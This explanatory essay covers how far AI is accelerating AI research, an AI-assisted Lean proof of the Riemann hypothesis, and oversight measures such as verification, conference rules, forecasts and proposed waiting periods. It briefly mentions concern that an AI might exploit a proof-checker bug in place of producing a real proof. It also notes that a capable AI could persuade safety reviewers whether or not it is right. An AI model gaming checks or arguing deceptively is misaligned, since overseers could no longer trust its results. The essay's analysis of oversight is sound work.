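Most other tests give the AI a fixed metric to improve. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, for example, covers 153 attempts by 18 models to speed up the training of a small language model, with some runs lasting eight days. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* accepts that agents now make progress on tasks like this, where success is easy to verify. But when Kirgis and colleagues gave agents open-ended research questions, expert reviewers rejected both of the papers the agents produced. The evidence so far supports Patel's argument as it applies to the measurable parts of AI research,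 but those may not be the parts that limit its progress.

### How much has AI already sped up AI research?

By their own figures, the companies use AI heavily. According to Patel, Anthropic reported that by August 2026 Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the 10% of researchers who used AI most went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 worth by the end of August. But spending more on agents doesn't necessarily produce better models.

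METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks trying to measure AI's effect on the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. It interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data. According to the summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

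The estimate is uncertain, however. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it is 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Outsiders also can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic blacked out most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other AI developers.

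Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why, if AI has doubled the pace of AI progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that. AI models improve partly because companies use more computing power to train them and partly because researchers find better methods. If each source provided half of the earlier progress, and total progress doubles from 1 to 2 while computing power still contributes 0.5, better methods must contribute 1.5 instead of 0.5, three times as much.

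Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, so the rate of discovery grows with the square root of the amount of work. To get three times as many discoveries from the same experimental computing power, researchers must then do nine times as much work. More generally, under this assumption, making overall progress *a* times as fast takes (2*a* − 1)² times as much work. The table applies this formula to METR's range.

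| Overall pace of progress | Pace of finding better methods | Increase in research work |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times |
| 2.9 times | 4.8 times | 23 times |

Cotra's estimate is about ten times, partly because the easiest improvements have already been made. Anthropic's staff informally report a similar figure of about 12. But the table shows that the result is sensitive to the overall pace, and METR's range for that pace is compatible with anything from a small benefit to an enormous one.

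METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a more direct measurement from a small experiment. Researchers randomly assigned people either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and asked them to make a training program run faster. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of work to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is the gain from using a newer model rather than the total benefit of using AI, so it doesn't contradict Cotra's tenfold estimate. It does suggest that better models still make people faster at a well-defined research task.

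### Would faster research lead to a fast takeoff?

Cotra's assumption about experiments also makes a fast takeoff less likely. Under this assumption, 100 times as much research work produces only ten times as many discoveries if computing power stays fixed. The gain would be even smaller if some advances need a large experiment no matter how good the idea is. AI's work on mathematical proofs doesn't face this limit.

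Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, considers this kind of limit the main reason to expect slower progress. In a conversation published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he doubts that a "software-only singularity" is likely soon, meaning a feedback loop in which AI keeps improving AI by many orders of magnitude with fixed computing power and roughly fixed data. He gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation is 2040.

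Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, thinks the same explosion has a more than 50% chance of happening. He thinks AI is slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, and that progress will probably accelerate a lot afterwards. He expects current weaknesses, such as how much data models need to learn something, to disappear relatively quickly.

Erdil's two figures are consistent only if the yearly chance is higher in the next few years than later. With a constant yearly chance, a median of 2040 would imply about a 10% chance before 2029, half of what he gives. The two events aren't identical, but his forecast resembles the mixture model for P versus NP in that either the feedback loop works soon or automation takes a long time.

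The loop speeds up or dies down depending on whether each doubling in AI's ability makes the next one faster or slower. The table shows how long ten doublings, an improvement of about 1,000 times, would take if the first took a year.

| Length of each doubling compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|
| 30% shorter | 3.2 years |
| 20% shorter | 4.5 years |
| The same | 10 years |
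| 25% longer | 33 years |

Doublings get shorter if better AI speeds up research more than the growing difficulty of finding improvements slows it down. A fairly small change in that balance separates a takeoff of a few years from one that takes decades. The problems solved in 2026 provide almost no evidence about the balance, because solving the Riemann hypothesis doesn't make the next conjecture harder, whereas using up the easy improvements to AI leaves harder ones to find. METR's study is more relevant, but it covers one company over about a year.

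### What limits the effects on society?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks that are easy to verify and on open-ended ones. They also argue that society will change slowly, at a pace that depends more on how people and organisations change than on AI's abilities. They criticise both people who assume that superintelligence would remove these human and organisational obstacles and people who want to protect existing institutions from any change.

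Their claim about society is compatible with Patel's forecast for 2030. AI could match the best experts in every field by then, even if hospitals, courts and companies take decades to reorganise their work around it. The two views conflict only over whether a very capable AI could get around these delays. Mathematics offers little evidence on that, because nobody needs permission to prove a theorem.

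The gap between AI's ability at measurable tasks and at other research work matters more for takeoff itself. If AI keeps improving at measurable tasks but people still have to choose the research questions and check the write-ups, how fast they work will limit how fast research can go. If people must still do a tenth of the original work at their old pace, research can become at most ten times as fast, however fast the AI is.

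### Which observations would separate the two views?

Another famous proof would do little to settle the disagreement about the speed of AI progress, because both sides already expect AI to keep solving well-defined problems. Success at video games would not settle it either. Patel suggests using unfamiliar games to measure general ability, but Erdil expects AI to be able to beat any game on Steam, a large online game shop, by the end of 2027, and his median forecast is still 2040.

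Waiting to see whether an intelligence explosion happens before 2029 would be slow and would provide little evidence about which forecast was better. Suppose someone finds Erdil's 20% forecast and a 50% forecast like Kokotajlo's equally credible. If no explosion happens, they should still think there is a 38% chance that the 50% forecast was the better one. If an explosion does happen, that chance rises to 71%, but by then the forecast would no longer be of much use.

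Several earlier observations would be more useful:

| Observation | If takeoff is near and fast | If it is slower |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI repeats its test with a new method that the models haven't seen | AI matches the human method and reports its results honestly | AI gets a small part of the gain or recombines known methods |
| Experts grade AI papers on open-ended questions | They begin to accept the papers | They keep rejecting them while benchmark scores rise |
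| METR measures Anthropic's progress again | The pace is well above twice the old one and still rising | The pace levels off or falls |
| A company's experimental computing power stays about the same | Progress keeps accelerating | Progress slows until the company gets more chips |

Researchers can also track the automation of individual research tasks. Epoch AI has divided the work of a leading AI company into more than 60 tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. If the ratings for choosing research questions and interpreting ambiguous results rose along with those for programming, that would support Patel and Häggström. If those two ratings stayed low while the rest approached 5, the two tasks would become the bottleneck that Kapoor and colleagues describe.

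The repeated invention test is probably the best of these for outsiders, because they can run it without a company's internal data. It has to use a method published after the models' training data ends, and the researchers must rerun the AI's experiments themselves before they trust its score.

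## What happens to oversight when people cannot follow the solution?

Oversight is people's ability to check, understand and, where needed, stop what AI systems do. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis showed that people can check a result quickly without understanding it. The communities that maintain Lean endorsed the proof within a day, while Alpöge himself still couldn't follow large parts of it. Mathematicians can accept this for a while because a program can verify a proof that nobody has read, but no such program exists for most of the work that AI companies want to give to AI.

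Alpöge released about 17 million lines of code in more than 175,000 files. Jay's *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (2026) reports that this is seven times the size of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and that only one of the files contained comments. Claude had also written the argument in ordinary mathematical language, but TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) reports that this version ran to more than 250,000 pages. Reading it at 100 pages a day would take almost seven years. Alpöge noticed that the first theorem in this version began by explaining that a number other than 1/2 must be either larger or smaller than 1/2, and decided to release only the code.

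### What the checks covered

Eight days before the announcement, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any claim that Lean has checked a theorem, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers all four for the classical hypothesis:

- **Does the formal statement match the informal one?** The statement is Mathlib's own, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
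- **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people compiled it without errors and got the same exported proof.
- **Does it prove that statement?** Volunteers wrote a separate file containing the statement and nothing from Alpöge's code. Two tools confirmed that his theorem was identical.
- **Is the proof valid?** Several checking programs accepted it. They worked on an exported copy that can't run commands, so hidden malicious code could not have interfered.

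A proof can also fail by assuming what it is supposed to prove. Sutherland (2026) found in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. The exported proof took up about 62 gigabytes, but the fastest checker checked it in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on a large computer.

A small part of Lean called the kernel checks every proof, so a bug there could let a false proof through. Breitner writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, which led to a short spike in discoveries. Some people worried that an AI might exploit a bug instead of writing the proof it had been asked for. Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try this without being told to.

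Running several checkers reduces the risk if they fail independently. If two independent programs each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of accepting a particular false proof, the chance that both would accept it is one in a million. But two programs that implement the same flawed logic would both accept a false proof that relies on the flaw. Breitner had just written con-leche, a checker that deals with this problem. It comes with a formal proof, based on set theory, that it can't accept a false theorem.

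### Does the formal statement say what people meant?

No checker can answer this question, but for the Riemann hypothesis people had an unusually good answer. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described the formal statement about 20 months before the proof appeared, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to suit the proof. The statement is also short. In words, if the zeta function is zero at a point *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor one of the numbers −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of *s* is 1/2.

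Leaving out the exception for negative even numbers would make the statement false, so no valid proof could exist. Making the statement too weak is more dangerous. If it covered only points with a real part above 1, where mathematicians have long known there are no zeros, Lean would accept a short proof that established nothing new.

Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* tests the release in a similar way, by removing one clause at a time. It notes that only the line about the zeta function comes from Mathlib. Alpöge's release supplies its own versions of three other statements about a wider family of functions, and the communities' endorsement does not cover those.

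Other famous problems are harder to state. Buzzard writes that one formal version of the Hodge conjecture relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that are not in Mathlib. The company Axiom has announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of symmetry. The theorem's meaning depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully. Even a one-line statement can look right but be false, such as a version of Fermat's Last Theorem he gives that allows all the numbers to be zero.

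About 38 (13%) of the roughly 290 papers with Lean code in OpenAI's October release have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a forecaster who counts every paper with Lean code as a confirmed solution will overcount. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support large-scale formalisation but warn that a badly organised rush would probably do lasting damage.

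### Knowing that a theorem is true and knowing why

For example, algebra confirms that the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*², but a picture makes it easier to see why. If you start with a single tile and add L-shaped borders of three, five, and then seven tiles, each border turns the square into the next larger one. The picture also suggests what to try with cubes, which the algebra alone might not.

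People who only want to use a theorem may not need to understand its proof. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, values mathematics above all for its consistency and reliability as a support for science. A reader of Computational Complexity compared AI proofs to a standard procedure for solving integrals by computer, which gives no insight but is what many applied mathematicians need.

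Mathematicians who want to develop their field have more reason to complain. Two weeks after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution, they were saying they had learned little from it, according to *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (Brumfiel, 2026). Another reader of Computational Complexity thought OpenAI had solved the problem without advancing the science. When someone asked whether the same was true of Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a third reader replied that it wasn't, because Perelman introduced techniques that mathematicians have since used elsewhere.

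The usual answer to this complaint is that people simplify proofs later. theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes an October prediction that people will eventually read the AI proofs, repair them where necessary and write enlightening versions, which "will take time".

The Riemann proof has already become much shorter. Volunteers could remove only about 8% of it by deleting unused code, and their version never compiled. But on 25 November, five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 76,000 lines, less than 1% of its original length. Rubinstein reports that six checkers accepted the shorter version, and Jay estimates that it corresponds to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics.

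That is short enough for a team of specialists to read, but they would still have to work out which ideas matter. Sernau's team also published an edition for human readers, which is about four times as long. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, but it still reduces the central inequality to 13 hypotheses that it does not prove outright.

Tao ranked three results that appeared on 20 November by how well people had "digested" them, and put the Riemann proof last. He noted that mathematicians can at least ask Alpöge about it. According to Torres, Aaronson expects that extracting the proof's ideas will take years.

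AI may speed up this work too. In October someone asked Claude for a clearer version of OpenAI's proof of the unique games conjecture and got one. But Lean can't check whether an explanation is faithful to the proof it describes, and critics have already reported that OpenAI's written Navier–Stokes proof doesn't match its Lean version.

### Five papers and a video

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, now tests whether authors understand their own results. Its committee says in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important open problems without understanding them. Such authors probably couldn't explain their results or answer questions at the conference.

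For the 2027 STOC meeting, each author may be listed on at most five submissions. Authors are no longer anonymous, and the organisers post every paper publicly. The call for papers allows AI in writing but requires authors to disclose any substantial use, and every listed author must be human.

Each paper also needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains the problem, the main ideas and the difficulties. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, AI may help prepare the slides, but a listed author must give the talk and be visible on screen. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

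Despite the limits, the public list showed 1,665 submissions. The committee had expected 1,200 to 1,600, and the two previous meetings had each received about 800. If the videos average 25 minutes, watching each one once would take almost 700 hours, or about seven hours for each of the committee's 99 members.

A recorded talk is also a weak test, since an author could rehearse a script that an AI wrote. Live questions would be harder to prepare for. The committee describes all of its new rules as experiments.

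Alpöge's proof would be an awkward case under these rules because he can't yet explain all of it himself. A conference can reasonably turn down a correct result that nobody can explain, since people attend to learn, but a regulator assessing AI's capabilities can't ignore such a result.

The video also describes how AI can split up the roles of an author. David Holmes, who helped write the Leiden Declaration, told Quanta Magazine that an author traditionally had the idea, wrote the text, took responsibility for mistakes and could answer further questions. An AI can now do the first two while a person does the rest. Hexagon, a new website for mathematics papers, asks contributors to state how much of a paper they understand.

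### Work that no program can check

People could trust the Riemann proof without following it because they had agreed beforehand on the exact statement to be proved, and a reliable program could check every step using little compute. In other kinds of AI work, the goal is stated less exactly, the checks are weaker, or both.

| AI's work | What others can check without following the reasoning | What they still have to judge |
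|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | Every step, using Lean | Whether the formal statement is the intended one |
| Training method | Whether it improves a model when outsiders rerun it | Whether the test measures the right thing, and whether the method has harmful side effects |
| Laboratory experiment | Whether another laboratory gets the same result | Whether the result supports the conclusion |
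| Policy analysis | Whether the figures match their sources | Whether it leaves out important options or effects |

Checking a training method comes closest to checking mathematics, because computers can repeat the test. But repeating it can take as much computing as the original work, whereas con-leche checked the Riemann proof in minutes. Reruns are still worth doing, because they would have exposed the inflated scores in Epoch AI's test of original AI research.

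Policy analysis is the furthest from mathematics in how easily people can check an answer. A policy's effects may take ten years to appear, and nobody can observe what would have happened under a different one. A regulator could ask the AI for predictions about the next year and score those, but accurate short-term predictions wouldn't show that its long-term advice was good.

Formal checking can cover some questions about AI safety. For example, Lean could verify that a program never sends data outside a given network, if people first define the program and the network precisely. Nobody has defined a safe AI model that precisely. So if a company asks an AI to argue that its next model is safe, reviewers have to judge the argument themselves, and a more capable AI may be better at persuading them whether or not it is right.

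STOC's approach applies to more kinds of work than Lean's, because a person can explain and take responsibility for an experiment or a policy recommendation. Relying on a person is much slower than running a checker, and it fails if the person has misunderstood the work.

### How could forecasts help?

An oversight body can use a forecast to estimate how long it has to prepare, but the median date is the wrong one to use. Suppose a regulator wants its reviewers ready before there is a 10% chance that the forecast event has happened. If the hazard rate is constant, that point comes only 15% of the way to the median date.

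Even this more cautious rule would have failed for the Riemann hypothesis. About a year before the proof, Metaculus users' median was December 2059, which would have put the 10% date in early 2031. Days before the announcement, the median was 2035, which would have put the 10% date in spring 2028. A late date is not a good reason to put off preparing, though an early one is still a reason to start.

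Changes in a forecast may be more useful than its level. The yearly chance implied by Metaculus forecasts for the Riemann hypothesis rose from about 2% to 8% in roughly a year, although the two figures came from different questions. A rule requiring a review each time the implied chance doubled would have led to two reviews before the proof appeared.

Reviews triggered in this way should take little effort, because forecasts can jump for poor reasons. The sudden jump in the market price for P versus NP could justify asking the leading companies what they have found, but not halting development, because a few people could deliberately trigger the rule in a market with little trading.

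Forecasts could also reveal when a company's private results are ahead of public knowledge. A regulator could ask a company's researchers to confidentially answer the same forecasting questions as the public. In the days before the Riemann announcement, anyone who knew about the proof would have put the chance of a solution near 100%, far above the public forecast. A gap of that size would show the regulator where to investigate without requiring the company to publish anything. This works only if the researchers answer honestly.

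Companies could also record when they obtained a result by registering its hash, a short code calculated from a file. Finding a different file with the same hash is practically impossible, and the hash reveals nothing about a long proof. Sutherland has published hashes of the Riemann files so that people can confirm they have the same copy. If a company registered a hash on the day a proof passed Lean, outsiders could later see how long the company had kept the proof private. For Alpöge and Buckmaster's August result on the Euler equations, the delay was about 16 days.

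### Forty-one days and a 60-day wait

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower improvement of AI models in *We Must Pace the Frontier* so that work on preventing risks could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes principles for a law, including that a company should wait 60 to 90 days after training a much stronger model before using it to help build the next. The wait is meant to act as a "control rod" on the feedback loop of AI improving AI.

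Alpöge's chronology runs from 6 October to 16 November, a span of 41 days. If he and Claude had started on the first day of a 60-day wait, they would have finished 19 days before it ended. A model can therefore help produce a historic result in less time than the proposed law would give people to examine the model.

But the comparison doesn't show that 60 days is too short. Amodei's rule would restrict a new model's use in AI research, so it wouldn't have stopped anyone from using one on number theory. The 41 days also leave out most of the preparation. Alpöge had been learning the necessary mathematics since his student days, and the first entry is based on a result that OpenAI had just published. The project is famous because it succeeded, and nobody knows how many similar six-week efforts failed. AI research also needs experiments, which take time however fast the model is.

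A wait of 60 to 90 days is long enough to run tests and, judging by the Riemann proof, to confirm even an enormous formal result, but it is probably too short for people to understand one. The wait may also start too late. OpenAI put its new model to work on the Millennium problems four days after training began and had the Navier–Stokes proof four days later. If the model was still in training, a wait that began at the end of training would not have covered that work.

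In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated how much the wait would delay superintelligence, using a takeoff model from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by only 126 days, because the company's researchers could keep using its previous AI model, which was only slightly weaker. Anthropic has promised a 14-day wait as an experiment, and a wait of that length delayed superintelligence by 37 days in the takeoff model. These figures depend on the takeoff model's assumptions, but they are far below the extra "year or two" that Amodei had hoped pacing could provide.

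Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait for each generation of Claude almost worthless. On what he considers an optimistic assumption, that six more generations will be needed once self-improvement takes off, the waits would total just 84 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, and probably an international agreement. Amodei rejects a general pause as neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

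### Should a solved problem trigger safety rules?

Suppose a law written in 2025 had required outside evaluators to examine any AI system that solved a Millennium problem before its developer could use the system for AI research. The public can understand such a threshold, lawmakers can choose the problems years ahead, and no company can train its model on an answer that doesn't exist yet. Lean can also confirm many solutions within days if the law includes the exact formal statement of each problem. A law that waited for the Clay Mathematics Institute to recognise the solution would apply years too late.

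Even a well-written threshold would take effect late, because a system must have the ability before it can solve the problem. By the time OpenAI had its Navier–Stokes proof, about 10,000 copies of the model were already working together. The model could have been useful for AI research, or dangerous in some other way, without solving any famous problem.

The signal also changes in jumps. A count of Millennium problems solved by AI would have stayed at zero until September 2026 and reached two by late November, giving no warning as models improved in the months before. A long list of problems that range in difficulty shows progress more gradually. On Bloom's list of 68 Erdős problems, for example, GPT-6 Astra solved two that earlier models could not.

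Companies can also easily withhold solutions. A company that would face new restrictions after solving a problem could avoid trying, keep the proof private or credit a human author. The threshold might then weaken the public evidence that forecasters and regulators rely on. Amodei's proposed law would also place evaluators inside AI companies with access similar to employees', as Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. These evaluators could test each new model on a fixed list of problems themselves, which would make a success much harder to hide.

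These faults matter less if the threshold works in only one direction. A solution to a listed problem would trigger a review if nothing else already had, but the lack of a solution would never count as evidence that a model was safe. The other triggers would have to come from direct tests of the abilities that worry regulators, such as breaking into computer systems or carrying out AI research without people.
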